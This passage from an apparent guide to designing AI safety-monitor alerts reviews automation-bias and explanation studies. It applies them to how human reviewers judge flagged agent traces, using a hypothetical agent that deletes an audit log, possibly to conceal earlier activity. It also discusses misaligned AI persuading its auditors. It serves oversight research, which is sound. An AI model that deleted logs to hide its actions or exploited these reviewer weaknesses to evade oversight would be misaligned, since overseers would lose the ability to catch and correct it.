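Gaube and colleagues studied 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-ray cases with advice that was wrong in two. Among the radiologists, 27.5% got both of those cases wrong and 28.3% got both right. Among the other physicians, 41.7% got both wrong and 17.3% got both right. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as AI advice, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. As in the mammography experiment, no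 group worked without advice.

A reviewer's stated skepticism is therefore a poor guide to what she will do. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found the same split between attitude and behavior in 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses. Each judged 21 fictional cases with an AI recommendation, which was wrong in 11. The clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). The true rate may be a little higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. The clinicians also rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations. They made these mistakes even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and earned or lost points accordingly.

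A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, is closer to the situation of a reviewer with a false alarm, and it includes unaided readings. Readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Nine readers are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that experience can protect people from false alarms, and that a company shouldn't rely on tests with senior staff if new staff will review the alerts.

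### When a verdict helps more than it hurts

A designer has to weigh the harm done by a monitor's bad advice against the benefit of its good advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for both. In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. They answered first without help, then after seeing a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, and again after seeing its verdict with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

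Let *q* be the share of verdicts that are correct. Let *G* be the gain in a person's accuracy from seeing a correct verdict, and *L* the loss from seeing a wrong one. The average change in accuracy is:

q × G − (1 − q) × L

This is positive when q × (G + L) is greater than L, which gives the condition for a verdict to help overall:

q > L / (G + L)

| | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Break-even q |
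|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | +13.4 points | −4.8 points | 26% |
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points | 42% |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points | 23% |

The AI's 57% accuracy was above all three thresholds, and overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points for students and 7.5 for qualified radiographers. Students gained about as much as their seniors from correct verdicts but lost more than twice as much from wrong ones, so a system must be more accurate for its verdicts to be worth showing to students than to their seniors.

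For a safety monitor, q is the monitor's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure because it also counts traces the reviewer never sees. Monitor A classified 99% of all traces correctly, but nearly all of those were harmless traces it didn't flag, and only 0.9% of its alerts were correct. Monitor B's overall accuracy was 99.99% and its precision 37.5%. With the radiography figures, B's verdicts would help an average participant and harm a student, while A's would harm both.

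The radiography figures only illustrate the point. Reading X-rays is a different task from reading agent traces, and some of the AI's verdicts there reported no problem, while an alert always reports one. A reviewer also knows that the monitor flagged the case even if the alert leaves out the verdict. The figures are uncertain too. Each person saw only three examinations, often on a phone, and the decline after wrong verdicts was not statistically significant, though the improvement after correct ones was. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them harder to mislead.

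The condition also treats every mistake as equally harmful. If dismissing a real case does ten times as much harm as escalating a false one, the gain counts ten times as much, and the break-even precision falls to 4.8 / (134 + 4.8), or about 3.5%, for all participants and to about 7% for students. Monitor B would easily exceed both thresholds, but Monitor A would still fail.

G and L also depend on the form of help, not just on the person. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), some forms of help were both the most useful when right and the most harmful when wrong. Xu and colleagues found a more favorable pattern on questions where their AI was unsure. Showing its two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. The second suggestion may have helped in some of those cases, but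 people's accuracy didn't improve significantly on the AI's errors, where a human check is most needed.

The case for showing verdicts is strongest when the machine is much more accurate than the person. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the machine was right 87% of the time. Showing people the machine's label raised their accuracy to 61.9%, and also telling them the machine was about 87% accurate raised it to 74.6%.

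This follows from the condition above, because someone who copies every verdict is exactly as accurate as the machine, and so benefits whenever the machine is right more often than she is. Lai and Tan's participants would have done even better by copying the label every time. In the 2026 study *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants also fell short of the machine, reaching 49.8% accuracy after seeing an AI's answers, although they knew it had been right about 76% of the time. People often rely on a machine too little as well as too much, and hiding an excellent monitor's verdict makes under-reliance worse.

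But half of the hotel reviews were fake, so the machine's label was informative whether it was "fake" or "genuine". A monitor with the same skill would have poor precision in a queue where harm is rare. A company would also have no reason to employ a reviewer if it always wanted her to copy the monitor.

### What a score of 87 means

Dratsch suggested showing confidence levels as a safeguard against this, since they could help the reviewer decide which verdicts to doubt. For that, the scores need to be *calibrated*, which means that each score matches how often cases with that score turn out to be real. About 87% of the alerts marked "87%" should be genuine. The AI in the radiography study was 99.3% confident in one of its wrong diagnoses.

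A designer can use past alerts to calibrate a monitor's scores. If reviewers investigated 200 alerts that scored between 80 and 90, and 24 were real, the monitor should show 12% for the next alert in that range. The order of the alerts stays roughly the same, but the number now shows how often similar alerts were real.

The calibration holds only while the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose a company calibrates its monitor on a test set in which half of the traces contain attacks, and finds that 90% of the traces scoring 87 are attacks. A score of 87 is then nine times as common among attacks as among harmless traces. If only one trace in ten thousand is an attack in real traffic, the probability that a trace scoring 87 is an attack is about 1 in 1,100 (odds of 9 to 9,999). An alert that still showed "90%" would overstate the probability about a thousandfold. Reviewers' mistakes can also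 distort the calibration, because each real attack they dismiss is recorded as a false alarm and lowers later scores.

Calibration can't make an uninformative score useful. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on three sets of deception problems, including one about sabotage by AI agents. The model's confidence in its answers was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration would have changed the percentages without separating the cases any better, so a calibrated display would have shown nearly the same percentage every time. GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the models that companies now use as monitors, which may do better. Its confidence was also different from a suspicion score, since a model can be very confident that a trace is harmless. If an alert shows only "confidence: 95%", the reviewer can't tell which of the two it is.

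A score that ranks cases well can still be hard to use. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, notes that how well a score ranks cases is separate from the range of thresholds it offers. If a monitor gives almost every suspicious trace either 85 or 90, the worse ones may get 90, but the designer has only one useful place to set a threshold.

### Whether people use the number

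Researchers disagree about how much a good confidence score helps. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people shown an AI's confidence levels followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with an AI, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they changed their answers.

The wording of an accuracy figure also affects how often people follow a machine's label. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the machine was only 50% accurate, which is no better than chance in a choice between two options. These participants still followed the label more often than people who had received no accuracy figure. When Lai and Tan added that this meant the machine was "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the label about 10% less, and the effect of the figure disappeared. An alert could use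 the same form, such as "12 of the last 100 alerts like this one were real". The experiment doesn't show that such wording makes people skeptical enough, because participants still gave some weight to a label they had been told was no better than chance.

Words such as "high risk" avoid false precision, but two reviewers may understand them differently. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, advises against simple high and low labels, saying they lead people to accept or reject an alert too early. Her experiment didn't test this, because every confidence display used a continuous scale.

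The study tested whether showing confidence is enough by itself. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated security alerts, using four displays in turn. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display alone, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with a panel showing what would have changed the AI's verdict, and 82% with a confidence bar and a written reason they could open. With the confidence display alone, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. Each person saw only four alerts per display. Nobody worked without help, so the confidence display may still have been better than nothing. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

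A displayed score can also change how sure the reviewer feels. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own judgments moved toward the AI's. This helped overconfident people, whose confidence then matched their accuracy better. But it is a problem for a company that sends a case to a second reviewer whenever the first is unsure, because a badly calibrated 99% can make the first reviewer feel certain, and the case then won't get a second review.

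### Keeping severity apart from probability

The 87 on the deleted log could mean that the monitor gave sabotage a high probability, or that deleting an audit log is serious. A single score doesn't distinguish the two. An agent that has a 5% chance of having copied a secret key to the internet and an agent that has almost certainly overwritten a colleague's notes might both score 60, but they need different responses. The reviewer should investigate the first urgently even though it is probably a false alarm. If the alert gave severity and probability separately, she could see why a 5% case was at the top of her queue.

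*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes also telling security analysts what probability justifies escalation. Its threshold is OpenAI's break-even precision without the effort of checking. If closing an alert about a real attack is ten times as bad as escalating a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst who sees "15%" with no explanation might reasonably close the alert, but she should escalate it because 15% is above the threshold.

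Chowdhury and Tanvir report that badly matched confidence displays increase missed attacks and that their own design greatly reduces the harm from errors. Both claims come from a simulation that used fixed rules in place of analysts and applied them to a public dataset of network traffic. The rule escalated anything above 50% for the ordinary display, 70% for the bad display and 9% for the proposed display. With one of the two detection models, missed attacks fell from 27,400 under the ordinary rule to 77 under the proposed one, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. This mainly shows that a lower threshold catches more attacks. The simulation also assumes that people would follow the recommended threshold, and the experiment with people that could check this has been planned but not run.

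The proposal also includes a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold. It defines the most uncertain alerts as those between 45% and 55%. These are all above the 9% threshold, so the rule could not have changed any decision in the simulation.

### Alarms with more than two levels

A graded alarm shows one of several levels of suspicion instead of only sounding or staying silent. The mammography software in the eye-tracking studies works this way, and one result from Taib and colleagues suggests that grades may help people dismiss false alarms. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked when they worked without it and 39% when they worked with it, whereas automation bias would predict a decrease. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy breast scan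 with three marks, scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, and only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, although they were also seeing the scan for the second time.

The software showed those readers nothing for regions that scored below 10, so they could not use those low scores. The large fall in detection came in the cancers the software had missed. Because readers can dismiss false marks, the researchers recommend setting thresholds to avoid such misses, but without adding many more marks. The median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, though heavily marked cases may also have been harder.

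The designer of a safety alert faces the same choice inside each trace. If the monitor scored the agent's later permission change at 30 and the alert marks only steps above 50, the reviewer sees one red line, and the steps below it look harmless. A faint mark on steps that score around 30 might get her to read the permission change too, but it would also mark many harmless steps in other traces.

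## Explaining the alarm, and why a wrong explanation can persuade

Suppose the alert about the deleted log includes a reason: "The agent deliberately removed a recent audit log, in clear violation of its instructions, to conceal its earlier activity." An explanation should let the reviewer judge the verdict instead of taking it on trust, and see where the reasoning fails if it is bad. She can confirm from the trace that the log was recent and that the engineer had asked the agent to delete only old ones. But the accusation of sabotage depends on "deliberately" and "to conceal", and nothing in the trace supports either.

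In experiments, people often miss errors in explanations. A fluent, detailed explanation sounds competent even when it is wrong. Checking it takes effort, sometimes as much as judging the case from scratch. The stated reasons may also differ from what led the monitor to its verdict, so a reviewer who finds no fault with them may still trust the monitor for the wrong reason.

### Written reasons

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of written explanations, using the version of ChatGPT available in the summer of 2023. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 factual claims, half of them true, which other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a short explanation from ChatGPT, the explanation with the passages, or a pair of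 ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim. ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same passages, and its answers were right 78% of the time.

| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
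| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged claims correctly 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanations and 73% with passages, and explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many said the quotes from the passages made the explanations convincing, even where the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

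The break-even calculation for verdicts also applies to explanations. Compared with no help, an explanation added 26 points when ChatGPT was right and subtracted 14 when it was wrong, so it helps on balance if the AI is right more than 35% of the time (14/40). Compared with the passages, it added 8 points and subtracted 19, so the threshold rises to 70% (19/27). Monitor B, whose alerts were correct 37.5% of the time, would barely pass the first threshold and fall far short of the second. These thresholds are rough because each group had only 16 people.

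ChatGPT's explanation also contained its answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by giving 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional language model called Theta that was wrong half the time. Some answers came alone, some with an explanation, some with links to sources and some with both.

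| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement in both cases, and it made people more confident and less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was right, 71% wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation and 28% if it gave one. The drop was almost as large when Theta was wrong. A reviewer who has no further questions will probably close or escalate the case at that point.

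Sources had a better effect, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. However, people opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some participants said an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but a monitor's citations may not be.

Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. One wrong explanation began by saying it was true that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions happened to occur in three of the twelve questions, and those questions may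 have been easier. But Si and colleagues also found that self-contradiction was the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation. A contradiction is easy to check because both halves are on the screen. A monitor that writes more consistently will give reviewers fewer of these clues, even if its verdicts are no better.

### When checking is cheaper than starting over

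Accepting a wrong explanation can be a way to save effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the cost of checking an AI against the benefit of catching its mistakes. A simplified version of their account fits in one line. Let *e* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the alert is wrong, *B* the value she places on catching the mistake, and *c* the cost of the cheapest way to check. She checks if:

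e × B > c

Suppose a reviewer would spend an hour to catch a mistake and thinks 30% of alerts are wrong. A check is then worth up to 18 minutes of her time. If checking means reading a trace that takes 40 minutes, she accepts the verdict. An explanation that quotes the deletion command might cut the time to two minutes, so she checks. But the same explanation might sound so competent that she lowers her estimate of error to 3%. A check is then worth only 1.8 minutes, and she skips even the two-minute one. Whether an explanation leads to more or less checking depends on which effect is larger.

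Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

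In later experiments, explanations helped more when they were easier to follow, as with a highlighted route rather than written directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more. These results support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against the reward for being right. However, the researchers counted every accepted wrong suggestion as over-reliance, including cases that the person might have got wrong alone.

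Explanations are easy to check in mazes, because a route through a wall is plainly wrong. If an explanation of why an agent deleted a file rests on a guess about motive, a reviewer has nothing so clear to check it against. The claim that the log was two days old is easier to check, because one look at the file's date can disprove it.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the view that explanations cause over-reliance. In the study, 208 people judged an AI's fact-checks, half of which were wrong. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. People used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts when there was no written explanation, 39.5% when the AI explained its verdict, and 32.1% when it explained what made it uncertain. None of these differences was statistically significant.

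The conflict with Kim and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Explaining the verdict raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.0 points in Warren's study and 4.6 in Kim's. Warren and colleagues had about 70 people in each group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but probably not one this small. The studies differ more in how often people accepted wrong answers overall, about a third of the time in one and about three quarters in the other.

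Several differences between the two tasks could explain that. Warren's participants could reject a verdict by choosing "do more research", while Kim's had to answer questions chosen because most people get them wrong. The evidence was also easier to reach in Warren's study, where 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. The researchers had changed the task after early testers read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the study's participants may have been unusually willing to read.

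Showing reviewers the evidence alongside an explanation is not enough if there is too much of it. In Si and colleagues' study, participants who had both ChatGPT's explanation and the evidence were given ten passages averaging 188 words each. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read the passages, yet when ChatGPT was wrong they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. The cause may have been the amount of text, the wrong conclusion they read alongside it, or the passages themselves, which lacked some of the necessary facts for about one claim in five.

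Explanations can also discourage people from looking at evidence. In Warren's study, 83% of the group without written explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with explanations. This did no measurable harm in the study, but it could in a safety review, where the reviewer may need to see a step that the explanation leaves out, such as the agent's later permission change.

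### Whether the reasons are the monitor's own

An explanation can describe the case correctly without describing how the monitor judged it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation *plausible* if it makes sense to a person, *useful* if it helps her reach her goal, and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

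Suppose the monitor flagged the deleted log mainly because the file name contained "audit", and then wrote that the file was newer than the 30-day limit. That reason is true, plausible and useful for this case, but it isn't faithful. A reviewer who believes it will assume that the monitor compares dates with instructions. She may then see no cause for concern when an agent deletes a two-day-old file called "access.log" and the monitor doesn't flag it. True reasons that she can check are mostly enough to judge a single alert, but she needs faithful ones to decide how far to trust the monitor on cases it didn't flag.

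Kim and colleagues warn that it is extremely hard to assess whether an explanation is faithful, especially without access to the model's internals. Before their main experiment, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine thought its explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers. Several participants who knew a lot about language models disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". Anthropic believes its monitors' reasoning is reasonably faithful because staff read examples of it, but a plausible, unfaithful explanation could also convince those readers.

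Another approach calculates which parts of the input affected the output. The result might be a heat map of the influential areas, as in the radiography experiment, or a ranked list of features. Two common methods work with almost any model:

- **LIME** makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to copies that resemble the original. The simple model shows which features mattered near this case.
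- **SHAP** uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each contributed. It replaces features with values from other cases and measures how the score changes, averaging over the different combinations of features.

Suppose a monitor uses only two facts to score the deleted log. The score is 50 if the file name contains "audit", 30 if the file is newer than the limit, 87 if both are true, and 10 if neither is. Adding the name raises the score by 40 if it is added first and 57 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, 48.5. Adding the file's age raises the score by 20 or 37, so its Shapley value is 28.5. The two values add up to 77, the full rise from 10 to 87.

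From those numbers, the reviewer can see that the monitor relied more on the name than on the age, but not whether the agent meant any harm. A list of separate features can also hide the relationship between them. Sun gives the example of a fact-check that depends on the same name appearing in both the claim and the evidence. Highlighting individual words can't show that link. In the deleted-log case, highlighting "30 days" and the file's date would leave the reviewer to work out that they conflict.

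For *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one security operations center. They showed the interviewees alerts about a network scan, in which an attacker probes a computer to see which services it runs. One alert came from a hand-written rule that fired when a single address sent more than 50 packets of a certain kind in a second. The other came from a neural network and was shown with and without the three most important features according to the explanation methods LIME or SHAP.

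One analyst liked seeing features "I never would have thought of checking" and expected to save time by starting with the most important ones. But as a group, the participants didn't think either kind of alert was faster to analyze. They said the neural network's alerts took more knowledge to interpret and didn't explain enough to support a decision. Many wanted to know more about the model behind the score. The rule's text, by contrast, was a complete and faithful explanation of why it fired. These were opinions about a few sample alerts, and the study did not measure whether LIME or SHAP helped anyone judge an alert correctly.

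*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further increase with the heat map was not statistically significant. These averages don't show whether the heat map helped anyone notice when the prediction was wrong.

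The same review describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated *counterfactual* explanations higher than two highlighting methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Counterfactual explanations show how the input would have to change for the AI to reach a different conclusion. Such ratings are weak evidence for choosing an alert format, because Kim's participants also gave high ratings to explanations of wrong answers.

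### Critiques that point to a flaw

A critique pairs a quoted passage with a claim about what is wrong with it, so the reviewer knows where to look and can often find out quickly if the claim is false. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code produced by ChatGPT. To create cases with known answers, OpenAI paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in the code.

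CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than they did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance was best for the people using the critiques.

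Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone, though not more complete than CriticGPT's, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. Contractors often deleted its comments but less often added new ones. If safety reviewers behave the same way, they will be better at dismissing false accusations in an alert than at finding problems it missed.

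OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT raised a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers. Part of this gap is expected, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT raised a problem. The critiques may also have persuaded some contractors to mark down good answers, and these answers had no planted bugs to check the critiques against.

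CriticGPT is old for a language model, and its successors find far more bugs. But McAleese and colleagues tested it on short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread over many lines. A reviewer may need to connect several steps to see an agent's misconduct, and a critique that quotes one line can make that harder.

### When the reviewer argues back

A reviewer who doubts an explanation might ask the monitor to defend it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues, examines how GPT-4 responded when 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did something similar to check its work. The consultants were using GPT-4 to help decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. Walsh describes the paper in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

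GPT-4 first added statistics that supported its recommendation. If the consultants persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, it also sent large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

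The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to defend its choice. Kim and colleagues also cite many studies in which language models often changed their answers when challenged. A monitor might therefore defend a wrong verdict or abandon a right one, so the reviewer can't tell much from how it responds to a challenge. She would do better to ask the monitor where in the trace to look, then look there herself. The consultancy researchers likewise recommend checking facts outside the chat.

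Newer models can be very persuasive when asked to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, including four world champions. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

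The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. They imposed both limits together, so the experiment doesn't show how much length alone matters. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of long explanations, since a reviewer might be persuaded by the length of one rather than by any claim she has checked.

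*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study, found that the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. If a company trained its monitor to write explanations that reviewers rate highly, it could accidentally make those explanations more persuasive and less accurate too.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could try to persuade the people who audit them. An alert should therefore label an agent's own account of its conduct as a claim, not as evidence.

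### Wording the explanation

The explanation that accused the agent of concealment put four claims into one sentence: the log was recent, the deletion broke the instructions, the agent acted deliberately, and it wanted to hide something. A better version might read:

> The agent deleted an audit log that was two days old (step 14). The engineer had asked it to delete logs older than 30 days (step 1). A possible innocent explanation is that the file pattern in the command matched every log in the folder (step 14).

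Each sentence makes one claim, which the reviewer can check by opening one step. The new version still supports the alarm but lets the reviewer judge the motive herself. No study has tested this format as a whole on people reviewing agents, and the evidence for its separate rules varies.

| Rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Make one checkable claim per sentence | Inferred | People in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues accepted fewer errors when explanations were easier to check, but the researchers did not vary the number of claims in a sentence |
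| Put the evidence for each claim beside it | Tested in part, with mixed results | Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers in the study by Kim and colleagues. Si and colleagues added citations and passages to explanations without a significant benefit |
| Include the strongest innocent reading | Tested in part | Arguments for and against a claim helped people when ChatGPT was wrong and hurt them when it was right |
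| Leave contradictions visible | Tested in part | People accepted fewer wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, though on different questions |
| Leave out motives that the trace can't establish | Inferred | The reviewer has no cheap way to check them |
| Keep it short | Inferred | AI lost its advantage over practiced debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its length and speed |

The hardest choice is whether to also show the reviewer an innocent reading. When Si and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's single explanation with arguments for both sides, people's accuracy rose by 21 points where ChatGPT had been wrong and fell by 14 where it had been right. If dismissing a real case and escalating a false one are equally harmful, showing both sides is better whenever fewer than 60% of alerts are correct (21/35), which includes Monitor B. If dismissing a real case is ten times as harmful,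 showing both sides is better only when fewer than about 13% are correct (21/161), which excludes Monitor B.

These figures come from fact-checking with full arguments on each side, so a one-sentence innocent reading may do less harm. But a language model can write a plausible excuse for almost anything. Given the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, ChatGPT defended it convincingly with an invented ranking. Torre was fifth. The innocent reading therefore needs a reference to the trace as much as the accusation does. If the command named the audit log directly, the reviewer can see at step 14 that the excuse about a broad file pattern is false.

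## Showing the evidence and withholding the verdict

The reworded explanation at the end of the last section still gives the reviewer the monitor's verdict. A more cautious alert could show only the relevant steps, such as the engineer's instruction, the date on the file and the deletion command, and let her draw the conclusion. She wouldn't have to search the trace for those steps, and she would have no verdict to anchor on.

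The most direct test of this idea is *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues. They gave separate groups of people different parts of the same AI-written fact-checks and compared how often each group was right.

### The fact-checking task

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

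The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for the job. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict. For a claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, its quotes gave the daily requirement (40 mg) and the amount in 100 grams of strawberries (58.8 mg). Someone who saw only the quotes would have to compare the two numbers herself.

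The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 61%. The checker was correct on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were correct on 75.1%, or 80.6% when several people voted on each sentence.

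The AI was more accurate than people overall, but people were more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers therefore tried *routing by confidence*, which uses the AI's answer when its confidence is high and people's answers for the rest. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers had chosen the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

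### Ten ways to show a fact-check

The main experiment compared ways of helping people with those 280 sentences. It had ten conditions, with an average of 72 people in each. In the table, "evidence" means the selected quotes, which always came with the search results. "No clear change" means the difference from no help was not statistically significant.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
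|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | 73.3%, higher | 79.3%, higher | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Evidence and explanation | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Evidence, explanation and confidence | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
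| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, explanation and verdicts | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, higher | About 45%, lower |
| Evidence, explanation, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84%, higher | Lower |
| Debate (two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts) | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without help, but only 67.3% fits the paper's other results.

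Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the explanation and verdicts raised accuracy further when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, people did far worse than with no help. They did worse even though the interface warned them in several places that the information could be misleading.

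Adding the explanation and verdicts to the evidence raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. By the break-even calculation from earlier sections, the fuller display is better than evidence alone only if the AI is right more than about 73% of the time (19/26). Monitor B is right only 37.5% of the time. With these figures, the fuller display would make its reviewers about 5 points less accurate than no help, and evidence alone would make them 3 to 5 points more accurate.

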